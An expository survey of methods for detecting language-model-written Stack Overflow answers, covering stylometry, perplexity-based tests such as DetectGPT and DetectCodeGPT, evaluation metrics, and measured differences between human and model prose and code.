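# Detecting language-model answers to programming questions from their prose and code

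## Programming answers, writing style and how detection is measured

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers have posted technical questions and answered each other's since 2008. Readers vote on the answers, which moves the best ones to the top of the page. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, which is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People soon began posting its output as their own answers. The site banned such answers, and its volunteer moderators needed a way to recognise them to enforce the ban.

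*SOGPTSpotter* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes two answers to a question about how to undo a recent commit in Git, the tool that most programmers use to record versions of their code. The human answer explains how to amend the commit, while ChatGPT's gives tidy numbered steps built around `git delete commit`, a command that does not exist. Readers who know Git would notice the error, but someone who needed to ask the question probably would not. Because people post wrong answers too, errors alone cannot identify a machine, and most research on detection looks at style instead.

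A language-model answer is one whose text and code a language model wrote, no matter who posted it. A mixed answer is one that a person and a model each wrote part of, or that one wrote and the other edited. The generator is the model that wrote a given text or piece of code.

### What an answer consists of

Suppose someone wants to remove duplicate names from a list in the programming language Python without disturbing the order. An (invented) answer might read:

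> A dictionary keeps its keys in the order you add them (**Python 3.7 or later**), so `dict.fromkeys` removes duplicates without changing the order:
>
> ```python
> # keep the first copy of each name
> unique = list(dict.fromkeys(names))
> ```
>
> It fails if `names` contains lists, since a list can't be a key. The Python documentation on dictionaries has more detail.

Most of this answer is prose, with bits of inline code, such as `names`, and a code block between the two paragraphs. On the site, the closing words would link to the manual. The bold type is formatting, and longer answers often add headings and bulleted lists. The code block holds a snippet, which is a short and often incomplete piece of code. This one does not run by itself because nothing in it defines `names`.

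The snippet is more constrained than the prose. A parser, the program that works out the grammatical structure of code, has to accept every character of the snippet. Python stops with an error if the last parenthesis is missing, but hardly anyone notices a missing comma in the first sentence. Conventions limit the code further. Python programmers mostly indent by four spaces and write variable names in lower case, and many run an automatic formatter that applies such conventions to every line.

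English is more ambiguous than code. The sentence "They saw the building with a telescope", an example from Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu's *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018), has two grammatical readings. Programming language designers deliberately rule out that kind of ambiguity, which is partly why code is far easier to predict. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) puts the gap at roughly 2 to 5 bits per token (a word, a symbol or a piece of a word) and reports it across five programming languages and three human ones. By one common comparison, code is 8 to 16 times as predictable as English.

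Java is more repetitive than English, and grammar does not fully explain why. When Casalnuovo and colleagues accounted for the difference in syntax, for instance by deleting keywords, operators and punctuation, Java was still more repetitive. They suspect that programmers stick to familiar forms because code takes effort to read, though they call their evidence consistent with that theory, not conclusive. Programmers can still vary names, comments, blank lines and the choice between equivalent constructions.

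The same study found code-like repetition in technical, legal and instructional English, and in the English of foreign learners. The prose in programming answers is technical and instructional, and is often written by second-language writers. It is probably more repetitive than a news article and less repetitive than a program, which is a problem for detectors tested on news articles.

### Stylometry

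Stylometry identifies who or what wrote a text by measuring its style instead of its content. Stamatatos (2008), in *A Survey of Modern Authorship Attribution Methods*, traces it to Mendenhall's 1887 study of Shakespeare's plays, when researchers counted word lengths by hand. It became well known through Mosteller and Wallace's 1964 study of twelve *Federalist* essays that both Alexander Hamilton and James Madison had claimed. Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, explains two of its principles that later researchers kept. One is to prefer very common words, because they appear in every text and writers use them without thinking (Hamilton wrote "upon" far more often than Madison did). The other is to combine many weak clues instead of relying on a single strong one.

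Authorship studies of programs came later. In 1989 Cook and Oman recorded yes-or-no typographic markers, such as whether a program contained blank lines, for eighteen short programs by six authors, and reported surprisingly accurate results. Krsul and Spafford (1996), in *Authorship Analysis*, judged the experiment fundamentally flawed. Cook and Oman had taken their programs from textbooks, whose code is often run through formatting software before printing. Krsul and Spafford also found that the share of blank lines in almost 1,000 files of C code clustered around ten percent, so a yes-or-no marker for blank lines distinguishes almost no authors.

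Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, matched contest programs to their authors among 1,600 programmers with about 93 percent accuracy. They sorted their measurements into three groups, each of which has a counterpart in prose.

| Family | Examples in code | Examples in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical (words and names) | average length of variable names; comments relative to total length | frequency of common words such as "upon"; number of different words divided by total words |
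| Layout (spacing and lines) | share of blank lines; tabs or spaces at the start of a line | length of paragraphs; number of bulleted lists |
| Syntactic (grammatical structure) | greatest depth of the syntax tree; how often one kind of node sits directly under another | sequences of parts of speech; relative clauses per thousand words |

A parser builds a syntax tree from code to represent how the statements and expressions nest. In the tree for the snippet above, the top node is an assignment, and its children are the name `unique` and a call to `list`. The `list` call contains a call to `dict.fromkeys`, which contains the name `names`. The loop with `seen` would have a quite different tree. Renaming variables or adding blank lines doesn't change a tree's shape, so syntactic features survive an automatic formatter, which removes most of the layout evidence.

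Caliskan-Islam and colleagues identified 928 features as the most useful for telling one person's code from another's. Of these, 44 percent were syntactic, only 1 percent concerned layout, and the rest were lexical. Separating people from models is a different problem, because the human class includes everyone who posts, rather than one author with one set of habits. *Whodunit* (2024) reused many of the authorship features to separate human code from that of GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, but features that work well for the older task may not work well for the newer one.

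Ordinary C and C++ compilers cannot parse a snippet that uses undefined names, so Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used a "fuzzy" parser that builds trees for the parts it can handle and skips the rest. The shortness of snippets is harder to fix. Their method needed eight training files per author, averaging 70 lines each, while the invented answer has one line of code and a comment. Stamatatos notes that in prose, too, vocabulary measures change with the length of the text, which makes them unreliable by themselves.

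### Features, classifiers and probabilities

In feature-based detection, a researcher decides in advance what to count, turns each answer into a row of numbers and fits a simple statistical model to answers of known origin. A common choice is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Anyone can inspect the fitted model and see, for example, that its predictions depended mostly on comment density. However, the model can use only what the researcher chose to count.

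A trained classifier is any model fitted to labelled human and machine examples. This includes the random forest, but the term more often means a neural network that derives its own features. The network converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that encode the text but have no readable meaning individually, and training adjusts the network to separate the human examples from the machine ones. Oedingen, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Code Detection*, tried both approaches on Python and got better accuracy from embeddings and clearer explanations from features chosen by researchers. A classifier also depends on the examples used to train it, and *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026) notes that prose detectors trained on one family of models may fail on another.

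Probability tests need no labelled examples, apart from whatever someone uses to choose a cut-off, and for that reason researchers call them zero-shot detectors. They start from the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarises how surprising a whole text of *n* tokens is to the model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) · Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens) )

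If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the perplexity is about 2.8, the same as if each token had been one of 2.8 equally likely options. A generator mostly picks tokens it gives high probability, so its own text should have low perplexity. The simplest test flags any text whose perplexity is below a threshold.

Perplexity is a weaker test for code than for prose. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025) argues that it suits code poorly because it weights all tokens equally, including those that syntax dictates, such as the `in` that follows the loop variable after `for` in Python. As an invented example, suppose a model gives each of ten prose tokens a probability of 1/4 if a machine wrote them and 1/16 if a person did. The perplexities are 4 and 16. If grammar makes six of ten code tokens nearly certain and the other four keep the same probabilities, the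 perplexities are about 1.7 and 3.0. The ratio falls from four to less than two, and ordinary variation between programmers can easily cover the remaining gap. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) also attributes the heavy overlap between human and machine code on a related measure to strict syntax.

Human writing can also have low perplexity. Casalnuovo and colleagues found that foreign learners write repetitive English, which makes a plain perplexity threshold more likely to misclassify their writing as machine-generated. Perplexity also depends on the model used to measure it. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) uses this dependence by training a small language model on each author's code, human or machine, and scoring every other author's code with it.

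Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, looked for a test less dependent on how predictable a passage is overall. They make many slightly altered copies of a passage *x* and compute

*d*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − mean of log *p*(altered copy)

A separate model alters the passage by filling in blanks. In the main setup, it replaced two-word spans until about 15 percent of the words had changed, and it did this a hundred times per passage. A large *d* suggests that a machine wrote the passage. A generator chooses tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its text lies near a local peak of its own probability function, and almost any small change lowers the probability. People choose words for other reasons, so a change to human text is about as likely to raise the probability as to lower it. For example, if a machine passage has a log probability of −120 and its altered copies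 average −130, *d* is the difference, 10. If a human passage has a log probability of −150 and its copies also average −150, *d* is zero, even though the human passage was less probable to begin with.

The test has two requirements that are hard to meet for programming answers. It works best with probabilities from the model that generated the text, but ChatGPT does not provide them, so in practice a different model has to be used. The altered copies must also remain sensible. Mitchell and colleagues expect random changes to lower the probability of any text, and a blank-filling model built for prose can easily break a working line of code. Human code would then lose probability as well, making it harder to distinguish from generated code. Yang and colleagues therefore used a blank-filling model trained on code, as Oedingen and colleagues describe. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) reduces the computation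 needed by comparing probabilities token by token instead of scoring all the copies.

*From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines training with a probability test. It adapts one code model separately to machine-written files and to human-written files, then scores each token by the difference between the two versions' log probabilities. A token dictated by grammar gets nearly the same probability from both versions, so its score is close to zero.

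### Measuring a detector

A detector tested on 100 human answers and 100 machine answers might flag 80 of the machine answers and wrongly flag 10 of the human ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 10 of 100 human answers flagged | 10% |
| Recall | 80 of 100 machine answers flagged | 80% |
| Precision | 80 of 90 flagged answers are machine-written | 89% |
| F1 | 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 ÷ (0.89 + 0.80) | 0.84 |
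| Macro-F1 | mean of F1 for the machine class (0.84) and the human class (0.86) | 0.85 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it drops sharply if either is poor. But if half of 200 answers are model-written, a useless detector that flags them all still has an F1 of 0.67, with a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 50 percent. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the model and human classes. This detector's F1 on the human class is zero, so its macro-F1 is only 0.33.

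All of these depend on the detector's threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the fraction of all possible pairs of one machine answer and one human answer in which the machine answer gets the higher score. If the machine answer scores higher in 9,200 of 10,000 pairs, the AUROC is 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank machine answers as more human than the human ones, which happens when the assumption behind a probability test fails.

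A detector can have a good AUROC and still be too imprecise to use on a real site, where the base rate, the share of all answers that are machine-written, is rarely one half. A detector that catches 80 percent of machine answers and wrongly flags 10 percent of human ones has a precision of 89 percent when the two kinds are equally common. If only 50 of 1,000 answers are machine-written, it flags 40 of those 50 and 95 of the 950 human answers. Its precision falls to 30 percent, although its recall and false positive rate are unchanged. Some researchers therefore fix the false positive rate first. Xu and colleagues, for example, report how many machine files a detector catches when it may wrongly flag only 1 percent of the human ones.

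### Where the labels come from

All of these figures depend on knowing who wrote each answer. Researchers treat answers posted before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 as human. This is a good approximation, though GitHub Copilot, which completes code as programmers type, had been on sale since that summer. Ma and colleagues set their cutoff a year earlier, at the end of November 2021. They also kept only accepted answers with more than five votes, where both the asker and the answerer had a reputation score above 1,000, and sampled 6,000 of the 16,847 that qualified. Their human sample is therefore closer to the best work of respected contributors than to ordinary posts.

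Researchers collect machine answers by putting the same questions to a model. Ma and colleagues used a GPT-4 Turbo version from April 2024. They gave it a plain prompt for a third of the questions, asked for step-by-step reasoning for another third, and told it to write as an experienced developer for the rest. They varied the maximum length, added filler words such as "you know" and removed giveaways such as "AI assistant". They then stripped formatting tags, special characters and extra whitespace from the human posts, which removed much of the layout evidence that a reader of the site would see.

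To build a dataset for detecting machine-written code, Oedingen and colleagues collected human solutions to programming tasks and had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, solve the same tasks. They ran test cases on both sets so that they compared only working code. *Is This You, LLM?* (2024) describes another method, in which a model translates existing code and the translation is labelled machine-written. For most of their training data, Xu and colleagues don't show the human original to the model that writes the code, because a detector could otherwise learn to recognize rewriting instead of machine authorship. One model writes a specification of the original file, and another writes new code from the specification alone.

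The main weakness of all these datasets is that they contain raw output, while real posters select and edit answers. Someone who posts a model's answer has chosen which question to ask and may have tried several times, run the code, cut the opening sentence, renamed a variable or added a line from experience. Each of these steps can remove a cue that a detector learned in training. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not fully cover answers that a person has partly rewritten. Xu and colleagues build mixed files by having a model complete a human file or refill gaps in it, and they label a file as machine-involved if any part of it came from a model. This rule is reasonable for a code repository, but on a question-and-answer site it would put a contributor who asked a model to tidy one line in the same class as one who pasted in the whole answer.

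The calendar rule also doesn't work for recent answers. There is usually no independent record of who wrote an answer posted in 2026, so researchers can measure a detector's false positives precisely on old posts but can only estimate them on new ones.

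## How the prose differs when people and models answer the same question

The simplest way to look for cues is to give a model a question that a person has already answered and compare the two answers. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) did this in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* for 517 Stack Overflow questions, using the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. That model is now several generations old, so their figures describe ChatGPT as it was in 2023.

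### GPT-3.5 against accepted answers

Kabir and colleagues drew the questions from a March 2023 copy of Stack Overflow. They balanced the sample by type (conceptual, how-to and debugging) and by popularity, and about half the questions dated from before ChatGPT's release. They gave ChatGPT each question's title, body and tags in a new chat. Two of the researchers then labelled its answers sentence by sentence, checking them against the accepted human answer and documentation. In an early trial, their agreement was 0.45 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.83 after they rewrote the definitions. They then divided up the remaining answers, so only one person labelled most of them.

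ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens, and the accepted human answers averaged 214. The human answers varied far more in length, with a standard deviation of 246 tokens, compared with 88 for ChatGPT's. Kabir and colleagues judged 77 percent of the ChatGPT answers verbose. Of the verbose answers, 46 percent repeated something from the question or from elsewhere in the answer, 33 percent contained unneeded background such as a long definition, and 22 percent included irrelevant material. About 52 percent of all the ChatGPT answers contained incorrect information.

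Kabir and colleagues found that 77 percent of model answers were verbose but did not report how many human answers were verbose by the same standard, so their figure is like recall without a false positive rate. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) reports both rates for questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to specify digital circuits. It found that 69.1 percent of the model answers were verbose, against 5.8 percent of the accepted human ones. At those rates, flagging every verbose answer would have a precision of 92 percent if half of all answers were machine-written, and 39 percent if one in twenty were. The real precision would probably be lower, because askers tend to accept concise answers and the other human answers are likely to be wordier.

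For the second part of their comparison, Kabir and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer 2,000 more questions and measured the vocabulary with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). This program has a dictionary that sorts words into categories, and it reports how often each category occurs in a text. They averaged each category over the ChatGPT answers and over the human ones, and then computed

relative difference = (ChatGPT average − human average) ÷ human average

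If people used a category 0.6 times per hundred words and ChatGPT used it 0.3 times (invented numbers), the relative difference would be −50 percent.

| Category | Typical words or meaning | Relative difference, GPT-3.5 to human |
|---|---|---|
| Fillers | "I mean", "you know" | −83% |
| Netspeak | "btw", "lol" | −60% |
| Informal language, overall | includes the two rows above | −54% |
| Authenticity | score for spontaneous language | −39% |
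| Discrepancy | "should", "would" | −36% |
| Negative emotion | "hurt", "cried" | −34% |
| Tentative | "perhaps" | −10% |
| Analytic language | score for abstract, complex thinking | +21% |
| Causation | "because" | +24% |

All of these differences are statistically significant. ChatGPT's answers contained 2 percent more positive emotion words, which was not a significant difference, but a separate sentiment model rated its answers as more positive overall.

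### From group averages to single answers

Sentiment differs clearly between human and ChatGPT answers, but the difference is nearly useless for detection. A sentiment model that Kabir and colleagues had adapted to Stack Overflow posts rated 85 percent of the ChatGPT answers positive and 73 percent of the human ones. With 2,000 pairs, the difference is undoubtedly real. But a detector that flagged every positive answer would wrongly flag 73 percent of human answers, and on an even mix its precision would be 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for flagging everything. A negative answer would be better evidence, in this case of human authorship, since 21 of the human answers were negative and only 2 of ChatGPT's, but almost no answers are negative.

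Fillers are also a poor way to tell individual answers apart, even when the relative difference is large. Dividing by the human average exaggerates differences in rare categories. Suppose 10 of 100 human answers contain one filler each, and 2 of 100 equally long ChatGPT answers do (invented numbers). The relative difference is −80 percent, but a detector that flags every answer without a filler would catch 98 machine answers and wrongly flag 90 human ones. In an extreme case from *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (2025), average filler use rounds to 0.0 for Reddit users and for all three models tested, yet each difference is significant at the 0.001 level because the sample is so large.

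Length is more useful. In 2023, a two-line answer was good evidence of a human author, but a long answer was only weak evidence of a machine. The standard deviation of the human answers' lengths is larger than their mean, so the lengths must be strongly skewed, with many short answers and a few very long ones. If we assume that lengths are roughly lognormal, as text lengths often are, the median human answer had about 140 tokens and the median ChatGPT answer about 253. A cut-off at 240 tokens would then catch 57 percent of ChatGPT's answers and wrongly flag 28 percent of human ones. Very short answers separate the two much better, because nearly a third of human answers would fall below 90 tokens, compared with fewer than one in a thousand of ChatGPT's.

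Kabir and colleagues also compared two answers to the same question, which removes the variation between questions. A moderator normally has only one answer and so cannot make this comparison.

### Register, structure and content

One pair of example answers shows most of the cues. Someone asked which of three JavaScript tests is best for checking whether a variable exists. The human answer names the `typeof` operator in one short sentence and shows the line of code. ChatGPT begins by explaining that the choice depends on the use case, discusses the three tests in turn, and ends with general advice on good practice. It also wrongly lists `null` and zero among the values that pass the first test.

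ChatGPT's answers differed from people's in tone and formality, mostly in what they left out. People wrote "btw" and "I guess", and they warned about side effects more often. In one pair of answers, about a C++ program that crashed, the person remarked that beginners often confuse "and" with "or", the kind of comment that comes from having seen the mistake many times. ChatGPT had its own stock phrases, such as "this will certainly fix it".

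Hedging is a weaker cue than the table suggests. Tentative words were 10 percent rarer per word in ChatGPT's answers, but those answers were about 25 percent longer. If the 2,000 answers were similar in length to the 517, a ChatGPT answer would have contained about as many hedges as a human one, or slightly more. The dictionary results also combine all questions, so they don't show whether people drop the casual tone when they explain a concept and keep it when they fix a bug.

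The structural cues are a restated question, numbered steps, a closing summary and extra solutions. ChatGPT often offered several solutions where the accepted answer had one. Of the answers that differed from the human one, 42 percent had a different number of solutions, which is about a third of all answers. In a small test with 12 programmers, one participant named the "header, body, summary format" as a giveaway.

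These cues depend heavily on the type of question. Kabir and colleagues found 87 percent of how-to answers verbose, compared with 84 percent of conceptual answers and 60 percent of debugging answers. They attribute this to ChatGPT writing step-by-step instructions for how-to questions and long definitions for conceptual ones. Earlier research they cite found that people also answer how-to questions in steps, so numbered steps are weaker evidence of a model there than in an answer about a bug. The ranking of question types was different in *When LLMs Over-Answer*, where requests to write code produced the most verbose answers, redundancy was also severe in debugging, and conceptual questions were comparatively less affected. A rule such as "expect padding in definitions" would have worked for GPT-3.5 on Stack Overflow but failed on the hardware questions.

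Content cues are errors that a person would be unlikely to make. The clearest is an invented command or programming interface, which is strong evidence of a model but was not common even in 2023. Code errors appeared in 28 percent of the incorrect answers, and 39 percent of the code errors involved a wrong or non-existent interface, library or function. That comes to roughly 6 percent of all answers. Only 2 percent of the code errors were syntax errors, so the faulty code usually looked valid. Sometimes the error was in the logic. For the crashing C++ program, ChatGPT recommended a condition that no number can satisfy, then explained that none can.

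Errors did not vary significantly with the type of question, but they were more common on less familiar topics. ChatGPT answered 45 percent of the popular questions incorrectly and 58 percent of the unpopular ones. Content cues are therefore most frequent on obscure topics, where the fewest readers can recognise them.

### What changed in later models

Much of the evidence on newer models comes from other kinds of writing, such as chat replies, news articles and stories, so it is a better guide to which cues have changed than to how strong they are in programming answers.

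Answer length varies widely between models. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, cites a 2024 comparison by Rosenfeld and Lazebnik in which GPT-4 gave shorter answers than GPT-3.5. In the mental-health comparison, Reddit users averaged 77 words, GPT-4 Turbo 160, Mistral-7B 332 and Llama 3.1 471, so GPT-4 Turbo's average was closer to the Reddit users' average than to either of the other models'. *RepoEviAgent* (2026) tested five models on questions about whole code repositories, and their average answers ranged from 1,260 words for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 2,553, with GPT-5.5 at about 1,775. Those questions call for far more explanation than a forum question, so the averages don't predict how long these models' forum answers would be. Still, the differences between models mean that a length threshold fitted to GPT-3.5 is of little use for current models.

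OpenAI's models now seem to hedge, which is almost the opposite of earlier assurances like "this will certainly fix it". Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then asked other models to name the source of each text and list the features that pointed to it. The descriptions of GPT's style agree that in news it hedges its claims and points out gaps in the evidence instead of making up details. If the habit carries over to programming answers, admitting what has not been checked is no longer a sign of a human author, and invented commands should be rarer. Gemini still made up named sources and quotations in its news articles, so the change is not general.

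Desai and colleagues also found newer habits that the 2023 dictionary had no category for. GPT's texts used aphorisms, balanced contrasts and curly quotation marks, Claude's had spaces around dashes, and Gemini's relied on intensifiers and stock phrases. The quotation marks and dashes remain when a poster pastes an answer unchanged, but they are the easiest cues to remove, since one find-and-replace is enough.

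Vocabulary range is a more durable feature, but whether people or models have the wider range has changed. The survey reports a 2023 study by Herbold and colleagues in which human texts had more varied vocabulary than GPT-3.5's but less varied vocabulary than GPT-4's. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) includes a test on 2,500 documents each from Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini. Lexical diversity was the most informative feature for the Gemini model and the fourth most informative for the GPT model. Other features differed between the two, with readability scores and the percentages of vowels and consonants doing more to separate GPT-5.4 mini from people. A classifier could therefore keep using vocabulary range, but it would have to relearn whether a wider range indicates a person or a model.

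Formatting varies by company and model version. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) sent 500 real user prompts to successive Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models and had an AI annotator compare each reply with GPT-4o's. The use of bold and italics differed clearly between and within the three families, but all three came to compliment the user to a similar degree. ChatGPT's style changed the most over time. In one example, where several models explain the abbreviation HTTP, GPT-5.5's reply is very concise, while the Claude and Mistral replies have more bold type and emojis.

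The same study shows that two versions of a model can write very differently under the same name. Meta released one version of Llama 4 Maverick to the public and entered another in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous replies. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference, the Arena version scored 0.97 for being more verbose and 0.96 for using more bold and italics. Users' votes help to explain such habits, since structured formatting and verbosity were the two traits that voters favoured most in Arena data from mid-2024. Findeis and colleagues also mention that OpenAI's models for a time brought up goblins excessively, because of a flaw in their personality training. Someone who knew this could have used the word as a cue, but only for those versions.

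These differences are in what models write by default. Kabir and colleagues gave no instruction about length, and asking for one sentence and a code block would presumably have removed most of what they labelled verbose: the restated question, the extra solutions and the closing advice. Headings and bullet points would probably go too, since Findeis and colleagues found that concise replies tend to have less structured formatting. The register would remain, but a short text has little room to show it. The human answer about `typeof`, for example, has no filler, hedge or anecdote. With a short-answer instruction, most of the usable evidence would be in the code and in whether the answer is right.

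### Whether human answers have changed

Human answers have changed too, partly because people now ask different questions. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a model to grade a sample of Stack Overflow questions about Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from an average of 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT's release to about 7 percent three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15 percent to 54 percent. The simple questions that drew one-line human answers have mostly gone. That alone should have made very short answers, the best sign of a human author in 2023, less common.

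According to *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025), the average Stack Overflow answer grew from about 20.5 lines before ChatGPT to 22 lines six months after. Allowing for the previous year's trend, the effect was at most about 5 percent of a standard deviation. By mid-2023, then, this drift was small compared with the gap between GPT-3.5 and human answers in Kabir and colleagues' data, which was about 21 percent of the human standard deviation, although the two studies count length differently. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) found similar growth on two other sites in the Stack Exchange network. Average answers went from 103 to 109 words on Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux.

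Liu and Shu also tested whether answers had become more alike, as one would expect if many people pasted text from the same model. The usual measure, the average similarity between the embeddings of pairs of answers, jumped on both sites after November 2022. They then replaced every answer with a random one of about the same length, which removes any real convergence in content or style, and the jump was slightly larger. Once they controlled for length, they found no sign of convergence on the technical sites. Answers may still have become more alike, but this measure does not show it.

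The best evidence on vocabulary is *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026), a study of 3.8 million answers on 170 sites. It leaves out Stack Overflow, which would have dominated every average. Liu tracked 56 words that earlier research had found models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", from 2019 to March 2024. From the second quarter of 2023, their use was about 14 percent above its earlier trend. Among 1,000 comparison lists of ordinary words with matching frequencies, the fastest-growing rose about 7 percent. Formal connectives like "however" did not rise in the same way when every site counted equally, so a general shift towards formal writing is an unlikely explanation.

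A 14 percent rise is very weak evidence about any single answer, because about seven of every eight uses of these words in 2023 would have been there anyway. Some of the most notorious words, including "delve" and "tapestry", did not become more common at all.

The rise also varied widely between sites. On the third of sites where people had edited answers least before ChatGPT, the words rose about 29 percent relative to the matched lists, but on the most edited third they did not rise. Most of this difference was associated with how often people revised their own answers. Liu cannot tell whether people who revised more used the models less or whether something else about those sites kept the vocabulary stable. The rise was larger on code-heavy sites, but most of that difference disappeared after controlling for site size, answer length and use of mathematics. Lists and headings also became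 more common on code-heavy sites, but those increases were no longer significant with controls, and headings had been increasing before ChatGPT existed.

Part of the rise came from established contributors. Liu followed 9,573 people who had posted at least three answers in the year before the release and at least three in the year after. Their use of the marker words grew more on code-heavy sites than elsewhere, though the difference was statistically significant on only one of the two measures. They may have pasted in model text, edited it, or picked up the words from reading it. In the last case, people wrote the answers themselves, but a detector that learned human style from posts before 2022 would treat those words as evidence of model text.

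## How the code differs when people and models solve the same task

Studies compare code the same way they compare prose, but their results conflict even on simple questions, such as whether models write shorter code than people. Most of these conflicts come from differences in the prompts, the models and the human code chosen for comparison.

Most of the measurements come from three studies. In *Between Lines of Code*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of code from open-source projects on GitHub. They gave CodeLlama, Meta's 7-billion-parameter code model, the first line and descriptive comment of each function to complete. In *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and colleagues (2024) used the same collection but a chat model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. They asked it to write each function from its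 docstring, the description at the top of a Python function. *Whodunit* used GPT-4 to generate solutions to contest problems.

### Spaces and blank lines

Shi and colleagues measured how predictable each token was to CodeLlama, then averaged the results by token type. They generated code at two temperatures. At a lower temperature, a model picks its most likely token more often, so its output is more uniform. The table shows typical token probabilities at the lower temperature, 0.2, converted from the average log probabilities.

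| Type of token | CodeLlama's code | Human code |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace (spaces and line breaks) | 32% | 6% |
| Comments | 22% | 5% |
| Operators | 39% | 16% |
| Names | 63% | 42% |
| Keywords | 18% | 12% |
| All tokens | 44% | 19% |

Some gap is bound to appear in every row because CodeLlama was scoring its own output. That doesn't explain why whitespace in machine code was five times as predictable as in human code, while names and keywords were only about one and a half times as predictable. The reason may be that people space their code inconsistently. In the human examples, one programmer put blank lines between some blocks but not others, and another typed spaces around plus signs but not around division signs. In a sample problem from *MultiAIGCD* (2025), a dataset of human and machine solutions to programming problems, the human solution had several blank lines in a row and none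 of the machine solutions did.

Shi and colleagues built a detector, DetectCodeGPT, on this difference. Like DetectGPT, it compares a passage with slightly altered copies of itself, but it alters only the spacing. The program makes 50 copies and picks one of two changes at random for each. It either inserts spaces at half of the possible places, three at a time on average, or adds blank lines after half of the lines, two at a time on average. Shi and colleagues argue that this breaks the code less often than refilling blanks does. (Python is a harder case than most languages, since extra spaces at the start of a line change the indentation, which has meaning there.)

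The detector uses ranks instead of probabilities. If the next token in the code was the scoring model's third choice, its rank is 3. The score rests on a ratio:

ratio = average log rank of the altered copies ÷ average log rank of the original

At the lower temperature, the average log rank was 0.32 for CodeLlama's code and 0.81 for human code. If the new spacing raised both by 0.30 (an invented figure), the ratio of the new log rank to the old would be 1.9 for CodeLlama's code and 1.4 for human code. The same increase produces a higher ratio for CodeLlama's code because that code was more predictable to begin with. In practice, the new spacing should affect human code less, since its spacing was already irregular.

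Shi and colleagues tested DetectCodeGPT on six code models, two collections of GitHub code and two temperatures, with 500 pairs of functions for each of the 24 combinations. They cut every function to at most 128 tokens. DetectCodeGPT's average AUROC was 0.83, against 0.77 for the next best method, which uses the log rank without any altered copies, and 0.64 for DetectGPT. It did best in 20 of the 24 combinations. Its average fell from 0.91 at temperature 0.2 to 0.75 at 1.0. Blank lines contributed most. On CodeLlama's code in one collection, adding only blank lines gave an AUROC of 0.870, and adding both blank lines and spaces gave 0.885.

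The detector does not need access to the model that wrote the code. With StarCoder as the scoring model, the AUROC was 0.93 on code from StarCoder, 0.92 on code from WizardCoder, which derives from StarCoder, and 0.87 on code from CodeLlama. But all six generators are small models from 2022 and 2023, and most of them complete code instead of answering requests, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the detector works on code pasted from a chat model. Every method also wrongly flagged one human-written function because its spacing was so neat.

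### Line length and names

*Whodunit* tested whether many such features together could identify code from a stronger model. Its human examples are 798 correct Python solutions to 399 problems on CodeChef, a programming contest site. All of them date from 2020, before GitHub Copilot. The prompt told GPT-4, in its June 2023 version, to act as an expert Python programmer and write two different solutions to each problem without explaining them, which gave another 798 solutions. The researchers defined 31 measurements and expanded some of them, for instance into one feature per Python keyword, to get 140 features. They then trained XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The training and test data had no problems in common.

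The classifier reached an F1 and an AUROC of 0.91. The AUROC equals the accuracy in every test that *Whodunit* reports, as happens when it is computed from yes-or-no decisions on a balanced sample, so an AUROC computed from the underlying scores would probably be higher. Precision and recall were also 0.91, which implies a false positive rate of about 9 percent. If one answer in twenty were machine-written, precision would fall to about 35 percent.

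The researchers worried that people could disguise model-written code with trivial edits, so they also tested the classifier without two features they considered easy to alter, the ratio of blank lines to lines of code and the ratio of whitespace to other characters. Both F1 and AUROC fell only to 0.89. The classifier did not depend on mistakes in GPT-4's code either, since F1 was 0.86 on the 161 problems where GPT-4's solutions passed the public tests and 0.87 on a random sample of the same size. Difficulty made little difference, with an F1 of 0.89 on easy and medium problems and 0.87 on hard ones.

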